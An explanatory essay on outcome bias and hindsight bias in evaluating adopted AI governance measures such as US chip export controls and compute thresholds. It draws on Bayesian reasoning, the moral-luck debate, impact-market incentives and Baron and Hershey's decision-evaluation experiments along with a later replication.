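# Outcome bias in judging adopted AI governance ideas in hindsight

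## Judging a decision and judging how it turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to let a known result change one's rating of a decision when the result gives no relevant information about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* with ratings of medical choices and money gambles, but people judge past public policy in much the same way. AI governance is the laws, company rules and other measures by which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. An adopted idea is a proposal that a government, company or other body has put into force, at least in part. Commentators tend to call such an idea wise or mistaken according to what happened next, so their verdicts can reflect a good deal of luck.

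The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Around the turn of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed remarkably well for their reported cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published on 29 January 2025, presented the models as a sign that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, presented them as a sign of gaps in the early rules that Washington could close. In November 2026, after Washington had tightened the rules again, a Shanghai venture capitalist wrote of the "darkest hour" of China's AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?*, from the same month, cites DeepSeek as proof that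 the controls failed. None of these later developments changed the information that American officials had in October 2022.

These arguments use several terms from AI policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to build and run AI systems. Developers often measure training compute in floating point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. An export control is a government restriction, often a licence requirement, on sending goods or technology abroad. In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps. OpenAI did this with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, releasing a small version first and the full version months later. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is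 a developer's published policy that ties the development or release of more capable models to stated safeguards. A compute threshold is an amount of compute, usually measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies.

### Decision quality, outcomes and two biases

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, options and aims available when someone made it. The outcome is what happened afterward, whether or not the choice caused it. DeepSeek's models came after the chip controls, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether the controls hastened the models, delayed them or made no difference. For that we need the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the adopted idea, or with a named alternative in its place. The policy effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual.

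People can judge a decision ex ante, from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know the outcome, or ex post, from the standpoint of someone who does. Baron and Hershey hold that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, since no decision maker could have used it. But they accept that a bad outcome can be a clue to what they call actor information, the things that decision makers often know and a later judge does not. An observer who knows only that a space-shuttle launch ended in an accident can reasonably start from the guess that somebody decided badly. Outcome bias occurs when a judge has all the relevant information that the decision maker had and still rates the decision lower because things went wrong.

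Hindsight bias is the separate error of thinking, once one knows an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Suppose a company's board releases a model after its testers put the chance of serious misuse within a year at 10%, and serious misuse then occurs. One reviewer insists that the testers should have seen it coming and that the true chance must have been far above 10%, and rates the board's reasoning lower for that reason. This is hindsight bias, because knowing the outcome changed the reviewer's estimate of the risk. Another reviewer accepts the 10% figure and agrees that the expected benefits justified a risk of that size, yet still rates the board's reasoning lower than after a year without serious misuse. That reviewer shows outcome bias, since the outcome affected the rating directly.

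Both errors can occur together, in which case the same event lowers the rating twice. They also need different remedies. A dated forecast in the company's files makes it hard for the first reviewer to revise the odds afterwards, but it does little to correct the second, who never disputed them. Baron and Hershey separated the biases in their experiments by telling participants the probabilities as the decision maker saw them, so any remaining effect of the outcome could not come from a revised estimate of the odds.

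### A good bet that loses

A single result is a poor guide to the quality of a decision because good decisions can turn out badly. A bet with an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 100 is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60 on average, while refusing it is worth nothing. Anyone who can afford the loss should take the bet, although it loses one time in five. Someone who takes five independent bets like this has a 67% chance of losing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), so a critic will probably have a loss to point to even though every decision was good.

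The mirror image is a bet with a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 100. It is worth −60 on average, and taking it is a mistake that pays off one time in five. Together the two bets give the four possible combinations of decision and outcome:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision (+60 on average) | Wins 100, four times in five | Loses 100, one time in five |
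| Bad decision (−60 on average) | Wins 100, one time in five | Loses 100, four times in five |

A judge who looks only at results praises good and bad decisions equally when they turn out well, and blames them equally when they turn out badly. The unfair blame is easier to notice than the undeserved praise, because someone blamed for a good decision has reason to protest and someone praised for a bad one doesn't. Governments seldom help to correct the undeserved praise because, as Baron and Hershey remark, nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

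Whether a bet is good depends on a person's aims as well as on the average gain. If losing 100 would make someone lose their home, they might count the loss as equivalent to 500, and the same bet would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20 to them. Refusing would then be the better decision, even in the four cases out of five where the bet would have won. The decision researcher Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote that an evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". In policy the stakes and the odds are not given, so officials have to estimate them. A critic may fairly argue that they estimated badly, as long as the criticism rests on what the officials could have known.

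### Three questions inside one verdict

People who call an adopted idea a success or a failure are usually answering three questions at once: whether adopting it was reasonable at the time, what the policy changed, and whether the government or company should keep it now. Whether adoption was reasonable depends on the information, options and aims of the people who decided, so the best evidence dates from before the outcome. What the policy changed is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, regardless of whether the decision was wise. Whether to keep it depends on its future benefits and drawbacks, judged using everything learned since adoption.

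Suppose a government requires developers to report every training run above a compute threshold. At the time, models improve mainly because developers train them with more compute, and officials have no easier way to find the most capable ones, so adopting the rule is reasonable. Two years later, an evaluator finds that all the developers above the threshold had already planned to publish the same information, so the rule had almost no effect. By then, the technology has also changed. Bengio and colleagues report a real change of this kind, with improvements since January 2025 coming increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training and from extra compute at the time of use. A threshold based on training compute alone might then miss some of the most capable models, and officials would have good reason to revise it. The rule was therefore sensible when adopted,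 even though it changed almost nothing and should now be revised.

The opposite can also happen. If ministers had rushed the same rule through without reading their own advisers' objections, and a report made under it had then revealed a dangerous model that nobody else had noticed, they would have adopted the rule carelessly, but its effect would have been large and the case for keeping it strong.

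The chip controls are a less clear case. Lin and Heim fault the rules of October 2022 because Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a chip that matched the performance of the restricted H100. According to them, the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. They still want Washington to keep the controls and tighten them. Their account contains two decisions, adopting the rules and waiting to correct them, and the officials who waited knew more than those who wrote the rules. A critic can therefore fault the delay without relying on hindsight, though a full judgement would also need the officials' reasons for waiting. The Brookings commentary claims that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers towards more efficient methods. If so, that was an effect of the policy, but it would take a further argument to show that officials should have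 expected it in 2022.

### Why AI governance ideas are hard to judge

Every policy raises these problems, but several circumstances make them worse in AI governance. One is that there are few cases to study. Researchers can compare speed limits across many jurisdictions over decades, whereas Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework, the category that includes RSPs, in 2025. With so few AI cases available, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of other industries, including oil and tobacco, and explicitly warns that AI companies may not share those industries' incentives or follow the same course. Such comparisons can suggest what might go wrong, but they cannot establish the size of an effect.

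It is also hard to find a country that the policy did not affect. Evaluators often estimate a counterfactual by following a similar place without the policy, which for the chip controls would most obviously be one of China's neighbours. But as demand for the most advanced chips fell in China, it rose in countries such as Malaysia, where data centres rented out computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The controls thus helped to shape Malaysia's chip market too, so a simple comparison between the two countries would mix the controls' effects on both.

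Technical change is fast enough to be mistaken for the effect of a policy. Lin and Heim report that over 12 years better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, which makes 18 halvings, or a reduction of about 262,000 times. On that trend, somebody was going to build a strong model cheaply with or without export controls, so an evaluator can learn little about the controls from such a model without first working out when it would have appeared without them.

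Many AI policies also concern rare disasters, which usually don't happen even without the policy. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of going five years without one then rises from about 90% to about 95%. Halving the risk could be worth a great deal, yet five quiet years are nearly as likely without the safeguard as with it. Those years would be about equally weak evidence for opponents' claim that the danger was imaginary and supporters' claim that the safeguard worked.

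Policymakers have to decide before better evidence exists. Early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. It points to the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, where demands for more evidence served to delay regulation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions taken on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. If that is right, a sound policy of precaution will include some measures that later look pointless, so one pointless measure is weak evidence against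 the policy. But the same reasoning could excuse any precaution unless its defenders can show what they knew and expected when they adopted it.

Finally, governments revise or revoke AI policies before results can appear. The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, a framework for controlling exports of advanced chips worldwide, in January 2025, and companies were to comply from 15 May. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced that it would withdraw the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that enforcement officials were instructed not to apply it. The rule therefore had no results to judge it by, apart from anything companies did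 in anticipation.

BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, in a new regulation on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The agency now also says that renting out such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which is likely to surprise many companies in the region, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Estimating what the 2023 rules changed therefore requires first establishing what they prohibited.

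## What an outcome can show about a decision

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when it reveals something the judge did not already know. Baron and Hershey divide information into three classes. Only the decision maker has actor information, only the later judge has judge information, which usually includes the outcome, and both have joint information. Suppose a company's board releases a model after reading a confidential test report. When an outside critic judges that decision, the report is actor information, the published description of the model is joint information, and how people later used the model is judge information.

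The critic can use the outcome to guess what the report said. Testers are more likely to have found flaws in a dangerous model than in a safe one, and dangerous models cause trouble more often, so trouble after the release is some reason to suspect that the board had read a warning. Baron and Hershey think this kind of inference is especially apt when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. But they add that an outcome reveals nothing about what the decision maker valued, so the critic cannot infer from the trouble how the board weighed revenue against safety.

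American courts have disagreed about the same inference. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer who had shot and killed a driver testified that the man had reached into his coat as if for a weapon. Most of the appeals judges held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because jurors must not have more information than the officer had when he fired. The dissenters thought this fact would help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. In *Hindsight Evidence*, the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin discusses the case and argues that courts should admit outcomes more often. In her account, an outcome is relevant whenever it is more likely under one side's story than under the other's.

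An outcome can also improve later decisions of the same kind. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck of cards whose proportion of red cards nobody knows. Someone who treats every proportion as equally likely will expect red half the time. After drawing one red card and putting it back, they should expect red two times in three, and after one black card, one time in three. If the deck is known to have 26 red cards and 26 black, the draw doesn't change what they should expect next. An early AI rule is much more like the unknown deck, since officials have little idea how companies will respond to it. They should use what they learn when they write the next rule, but the people who wrote the first one didn't have that information.

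### How far one outcome should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let S mean that an idea was sound, in the sense of a good decision when somebody adopted it, let U mean that it was unsound, and let G mean that it turned out well. The probability that an idea was both sound and successful is P(S) × P(G given S). It is also P(G) × P(S given G). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(G) gives

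P(S given G) = P(S) × P(G given S) / P(G), where P(G) = P(S) × P(G given S) + P(U) × P(G given U).

Suppose that sound ideas turn out well 70% of the time and unsound ones 50%, and that a critic starts out 50% confident that an idea was sound. After a good outcome, the critic's confidence should rise to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25), or about 58%. After a bad outcome, which happens to 30% of sound ideas and 50% of unsound ones, it should fall to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25), or 37.5%.

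The same calculation is quicker in odds. The critic multiplies the odds held beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the outcome is if the idea was sound than if it was unsound. Here a good outcome has a ratio of 70/50, or 1.4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.4 to 1. Wittlin uses the example of a juror who thinks there is a 25% chance that a defendant is guilty, or odds of 1 to 3. Testimony that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent should move the juror to odds of 6 to 3, or a two in three chance of guilt.

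The bad outcome lowers the undecided critic's belief by 12.5 points, and the good one raises it by only about 8. Some of the extra weight people give to failures is therefore reasonable, at least where failures are the rarer result. But the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to zero. Before the outcome is known, the critic has a 60% chance of ending at 58.3% and a 40% chance of ending at 37.5%, which average to the original 50%. So anyone who would lower their opinion of an idea after a failure must be willing to raise it after a success.

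The ratio is 1 when the judge already knows everything that connects the decision with its result, as in a bet with known stakes and odds. Critics of AI policy rarely know that much, so they are usually justified in updating somewhat on the outcome, and the argument is about how much.

One outcome should change a critic's belief only slightly unless sound and unsound ideas succeed at very different rates. Suppose the critic wants to know whether an agency generally writes sound rules, using the same success rates of 70% for sound rules and 50% for unsound ones. If seven of ten rules turned out well, the critic's belief that the agency's rules are generally sound would rise from 50% to about 69%. Reaching 96% would take about 40 rules, 28 of them successful. The calculation also assumes that each rule succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful for AI rules, since a single technical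 advance can undermine several at once. The 70% and 50% are invented, because nobody has a record of AI governance decisions long enough to estimate the true rates. If sound rules succeeded only 52% of the time, a single success would raise the critic's belief from 50% to just 51%.

### Years in which nothing happens

The evidence is even weaker when disasters are rare. The earlier safeguard halves a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe if it works. Five years without a catastrophe are 95.1% likely if it works and 90.4% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so someone who began with a 50% belief that the safeguard works should now believe it at 51.3%. Reaching 95% would take about 290 years without a catastrophe, and even a safeguard that works would have only about a 5% chance of going that long without one.

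A third possibility is that there was never any danger. Someone who begins by giving the three explanations equal weight should end up almost where they started:

| Explanation | Chance of five quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no danger | 100% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| The danger was real and the safeguard halved it | 95.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The danger was real and the safeguard did nothing | 90.4% | 33.3% | 31.7% |

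When nothing has happened, an opponent who argues that the safeguard was unnecessary has gained less than two points. A supporter who argues that it worked has gained nothing when all the explanations are considered, because the quiet years are slightly stronger evidence that there was no danger. Most of the confidence on either side must come from what people already believed about the size of the risk.

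A catastrophe would be more informative. If one occurred in the first year, the ratio would be 1% to 2%, and confidence that the safeguard works would fall substantially, from 50% to 33%. There would still be one chance in three that the safeguard had been halving the risk.

Evaluators can learn much faster from frequent smaller events if these have the same causes as the catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard that works also reduces the expected number of minor security breaches from 20 a year to 10, and that breaches happen independently. A year with 10 breaches is about 21 times as likely if the safeguard works as if it doesn't, which raises a 50% belief that it works to about 96%. However, it is hard to show that minor breaches predict a catastrophe, and companies may report fewer of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

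All these beliefs concern the policy effect, and they bear only indirectly on whether officials decided well.

### When judging by outcomes is justified

Because some updating is legitimate, researchers can't show that people are biased merely by showing that outcomes affect their ratings. Hershey and Baron, who had demonstrated outcome bias in 1988, began an exchange about this with *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) in the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*. The exchange ran until 1995. According to their opponent, the psychologist Raanan Lipshitz, they criticised existing research for failing to establish that judgment by outcomes is a bias.

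Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An example of this fallacy is reasoning that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it must have rained, when somebody may have washed the street. The probabilistic version would be that bad decisions tend to lead to bad outcomes, this outcome was bad, and therefore the decision was probably bad.

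That argument is indeed invalid. Suppose an agency's decisions are sound 90% of the time and, as before, bad outcomes follow 30% of sound decisions and 50% of unsound ones. After a bad outcome, the chance that the decision was sound is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05), or about 84%. A critic who concludes that the agency probably blundered is therefore wrong. But the chance of a blunder has still risen from 10% to about 16%, and saying so is no fallacy. Hershey and Baron's criticism depends only on this smaller claim. If participants knew less than the decision maker, their lower ratings after a failure might be a reasonable revision, so the ratings alone would not show bias. Pointing out the fallacy would be a good objection to most newspaper verdicts on failed policies, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the studies.

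Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. In *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, Lipshitz and Barak tested whether success or failure changes how well a decision seems to fit accepted norms, how good the process behind it seems, and how far people see the decision maker as the cause of the result. These questions are reasonable whether or not judging by outcomes is a bias, because a minister who expects people to judge her by results will choose differently either way. Still, a reader deciding whether to trust a verdict on an adopted idea needs to know how much of that verdict is error, and so cannot avoid Hershey and Baron's question.

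Some philosophers would let a judge consider the outcome even when the judge has all the information the decision maker had. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that people can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. He imagines an analyst who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten part of the statistical formula. One version puts the chance of cancer after exposure at 99.9% and the other at 0.1%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the analyst should become far more confident in the first version, although the original data have not changed.

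Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* applies a similar argument to forecasts. It begins with policy debates in which people insist that their failed predictions were rational at the time. Bronfman grants that they may be right, but argues that a claim about what it was rational to expect itself implies predictions. Events that it is rational to be confident of usually happen, so when one doesn't, that is some evidence that the confidence was misplaced. A critic can treat the failure as a clue that forecasters may have misread evidence they already had, without blaming them for failing to see the future. This answers the objection that such criticism is unfair because nobody could have known the outcome.

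This defence of hindsight covers only modest revisions. Suppose a reviewer has read everything that a board read before releasing a model, and can't decide whether the evidence supported a 30% or a 60% chance of serious misuse. The reviewer's average estimate is 45%. Misuse then occurs. Because misuse is twice as likely at 60% as at 30%, the reviewer should now give the higher figure a weight of two-thirds, which raises the average estimate to 50%. A reviewer who declares that the misuse was obviously coming has revised much further than the evidence allows. Hedden accepts that people may revise too far, or for reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. He uses "hindsight bias" for any upward revision, whereas most psychologists reserve it for an exaggerated one, so part of his disagreement with them is about the definition.

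### Rewarding results

There can be good reasons to reward results even when they are poor evidence of how well someone decided. The economist Bengt Holmström supplied the standard argument in 1979, in a model of an employer who can see what a worker achieves but not how hard the worker tries. If the employer doesn't mind risk and the worker does, the best pay s for a result x satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

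Here u′ is the extra satisfaction the worker gets from a little more pay, f is the probability density of the result when the worker makes effort a, and fₐ is how fast that density changes as effort rises. The constants λ and μ are set so that the worker is willing to take the job and make the effort. The last fraction acts as the likelihood ratio, so pay should be higher for results that greater effort makes relatively more likely. This leads to Holmström's informativeness principle, which is that a contract should depend on a piece of information if and only if it adds something about the worker's effort to what the employer can already observe.

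Suppose careful safety testing costs a developer 2 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 70%. A funder who cannot observe the testing promises a reward R for a good outcome. The developer gains from testing if 0.7R − 2 is more than 0.5R, so R must be above 10. A developer who tests carefully will still get nothing 30% of the time. The funder can be confident that the developer tested, because the offer made testing worthwhile, but must still withhold the reward after a bad outcome, since paying it regardless would remove the reason to test. A person can therefore lose a reward because of a bad outcome without anyone believing that they decided badly.

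The principle also shows when to ignore outcomes. If an auditor can establish exactly how carefully the developer tested, the outcome adds no information about care, and basing pay on it only exposes the developer to luck. If a newly discovered method of attack harms the whole industry, the funder should also take that into account when judging the developer's outcome.

Similar reasoning supports punishing people for harm when their motives and precautions are hidden. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, because a judge seldom knows exactly what the person knew, and the harm is a clue to their negligence. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik discusses two drivers who speed through a red light, one of whom hits a child. The collision is some evidence that this driver was more reckless, perhaps not even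 looking at the road. If the law punished only running the light, a driver who had already decided to run it would also have less reason to watch for children.

Rewarding results has a drawback, however, because credit and blame seldom match the real stakes. Suppose an official would get one unit of credit for winning the earlier bet, which has an 80% chance of success, and five units of blame for losing it. The official's expected return is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the official will turn the bet down even though it would gain the public 60 on average.

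### Moral luck

Philosophers call a related dispute the problem of moral luck, after two papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published under that title in 1976. Nagel observed that people commonly believe it is unfair to blame others for what they can't control, yet they blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than an equally careless driver who meets no child. He thought the conflict lay within the idea of moral judgment itself and offered no solution. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. In his view, only success could justify the painter's choice, and because success depended partly on luck, the choice could not be fully justified when the painter made it.

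If Williams is right, the justification of some decisions depends on their outcome, and decision theorists are wrong to dismiss results entirely. His example is most persuasive for a personal project that the chooser later sees as the meaning of his life. It is less persuasive for officials, who take risks with other people's interests and owe those people reasons when they decide.

Tomasik argues that philosophers should stop asking how blameworthy someone is in themselves and ask which judgments would lead to better behaviour. He imagines a doctor choosing between a treatment that is certain to cause a patient 10 minutes of pain and one with a 10% chance of causing 20 minutes. The second causes 2 minutes of pain on average, so observers should praise the doctor for choosing it even when the patient is unlucky, because they want the next doctor to choose it too. Tomasik also reports the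 philosopher Alastair Norcross's objection that punishing a scapegoat who had always acted as well as possible might sometimes do good, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had acted wrongly. Tomasik concedes that this is a good objection to defining wrongness by whether punishment would be useful. It is also a reason to separate the question of whom to reward or punish from the question of who decided well.

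### Paying for good results afterwards

Payment by results becomes dangerous when people can share in a project's gains but not its losses. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt raised this problem in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). In an impact market, investors pay for a charitable project at the start and hold certificates in it, which a funder may buy later if the project has done good. Supporters building such a market argued that it would save a lot of work, because a funder who expects one grant in ten to succeed could wait and evaluate only the successes, leaving investors to find promising projects.

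A certificate can't be worth less than nothing, so a harmful project can still be profitable. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so nobody should start it. But if a funder pays 10 for success and nothing for failure, its backers expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5 before costs. They would expect to profit at any cost below 5, even if they all believed the project would do more harm than good. Denis Drescher, one of the market's builders, called this a distribution mismatch, because investors' possible profits do not match the project's possible effects on the world. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on risks to human survival, where a project can accidentally do harm by spreading dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI companies.

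One remedy is for funders to pay according to a project's ex ante value whenever that is lower than the good it actually did. The project above would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, since its ex ante value was −5. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would keep to this rule, because "buy the impact you like" is much simpler. Hindsight bias would also undermine it. If a funder evaluating the project after it succeeded misremembered its chance of success as 80% rather than 50%, they would calculate its ex ante value as 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4. Any remembered chance above two in three would make the value positive.

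Careful funders can't solve the problem alone, because the price of a certificate depends on whoever will pay the most. If nine funders refuse to reward the project and a tenth is willing to pay 10 for success, investors will still expect 5. The market's builders replied that anyone with money can already reward whatever they like, and that an impact market is a kind of prize contest, which people have run for a long time. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt grant that ordinary charity has a similar weakness, because a project needs only one enthusiastic funder. They think impact markets make it much worse, because investors can also profit from a project's luck. Their argument is stronger where the possible harm is large, so it applies more to a prize for a successful experiment with a dangerous virus than to a prize for a good essay, which can tempt people into wasting time.

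Commenters on the post suggested making backers pay for failures. A project might have to put up collateral, which the funder would destroy if the project turned out harmful. In the example, collateral of 10 would reduce the backers' expected profit to zero (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0), and collateral of 20 would make their expected result −5, the same as the world's. The commenter who proposed this noted that too high a sum would deter good but risky projects. Another proposal was to require insurance against the harm. Insurers would estimate the risk in advance and pay according to the actual damage. For the worst AI risks, though, no insurer or deposit could cover the loss, so somebody would still have to judge the project before it began.

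## Experiments in which people rate the same decision after different outcomes

An experimenter can separate outcome bias from reasonable updating by giving participants everything the decision maker knew and changing only the outcome. Baron and Hershey ran five such experiments with students, three of them about medical choices.

### A heart operation with an 8% death rate

In their main case, a 55-year-old man has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies.

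Baron and Hershey set the operation's risk of death at 8% because pilot tests showed that this made the decision look difficult. Counting only years of life, the operation is the better choice. If survivors live to 70, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 painful years without it.

The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 to −3. A 3 meant the decision was so clearly right that the opposite would have been inexcusable, and a −3 meant the decision was inexcusable. A 1 meant it was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and a 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good.

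In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions, including the heart case and a similar one about a liver operation. Each student saw both endings of each case, spaced as far apart as possible. On average, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. Among 140 pairs that differed only in the ending, they rated the success higher in 44.3%, the failure higher in 9.3%, and both the same in 46.4%. Many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the average probably understates the effect on someone who saw only one ending.

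Some participants may have suspected, despite the instructions, that the physician knew more than the description revealed. Baron and Hershey therefore included versions in which the patient made the decision. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.80 points when the physician decided and 0.48 when the patient did. Suspicion of the physician could explain why the first gap was larger, but it can't easily explain the gap that remained when the patient decided.

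The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, yet each of those four had rated successes higher, by an average of 0.29 to 1.43 points.

### Useless tests, lost gambles and lucky classmates

One possible cause of the bias is attention. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death, which then seems a stronger argument against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this in a second experiment by asking 41 students to rate both the choice itself and the importance of the arguments for and against it. Students again rated decisions higher when they turned out well, by 3.5 to 5 points on a scale from 30 to −30, depending on the type of case. But the outcome changed the weight they gave to the arguments only when a physician had decided on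 surgery, so attention is at most part of the explanation.

The same experiment included a case with a mathematically correct answer. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer that is curable but more painful to treat if treatment starts late. She and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy people. After a positive result the chance of cancer would be

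(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%.

Even a positive result would leave the chance below 20%, so the X-ray could not change the treatment, and it had its own costs and dangers. The physician should have skipped it. Yet students gave the physician who ordered it 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer, while the physician who skipped it got −1.0 and −9.3 for the same outcomes. The outcome shifted ratings by about 6 to 8 points, and the preference for doing something shifted them by about 18 to 20. If people judge AI safety measures the same way, a regulator may get more credit for ordering a pointless check than for correctly deciding against it, whatever happens afterwards.

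The third experiment used money because students could be more confident that a description of a gamble left nothing out. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or spin a roulette wheel for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although the odds were the same both times.

In the gambling cases, Baron and Hershey could also tell students what would have happened had the man chosen differently, which a physician usually can't know. When he took the $200, students rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. Across all the gambles, the result of the chosen option changed ratings by about 10 points and the result of the unchosen option by about 5. Policy evaluators need to know the counterfactual,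 but learning it can distort their view of whether adoption was reasonable.

The students might have taken a "bad decision" to mean one that ended badly. In a fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore asked 29 students to also predict the physician's future competence, on a scale from 0 for the least competent physician in the United States to 100 for the most competent. They explained that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation, so its result could not reflect surgical skill. They also discarded ratings from students who thought that the outcome ought to count. The remaining students still rated the decisions 2.9 points higher after a success, on the 60-point scale, and the physicians' competence 3.4 points higher, though these effects are small. In their comments, some of the students who defended using the outcome treated luck as a lasting trait and a good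 result as a sign that the physician had it, which may be one reason they used the outcome.

In the last experiment, students trusted the person who had chosen worse. Baron asked 111 people in his course on thinking and decision making to imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the next card was red. The ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards. The mystery deck had unknown proportions, like the deck in Baron and Hershey's example of learning from an outcome. In two of the four versions, the classmate chose the mystery deck first and the ordinary deck second.

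A red card from the mystery deck makes another red card more likely, so switching to the ordinary deck was a mistake after a red card but correct after a black one. The classmate who lost had therefore made the better second choice. Participants showed their trust in the classmate by how much money they would accept, or pay, to let the classmate make two more choices for them. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could guess the experiment's purpose by comparing endings.

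### The replication with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each participant read one version of the case, with one outcome and either a physician or a patient making the decision. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions correctly, including who had made the decision and what percentage of people died from the operation.

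| Who decided | Study | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Aiyer and colleagues report these differences as d = 1.10 for the physician and d = 0.77 for the patient. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.10 means that a randomly chosen person who read about the success has about a 78% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the failure. The chance is about 71% for a d of 0.77, and it would be 50% if the outcome had no effect.

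On average, readers rated the operation almost "correct, all things considered" when it succeeded. When the patient died, the average rating fell to between an even choice and a mildly correct one, so readers on average still did not call the operation a mistake. Neither study included a group that read the case without an ending, so it is unclear whether the success raised the ratings or the failure lowered them.

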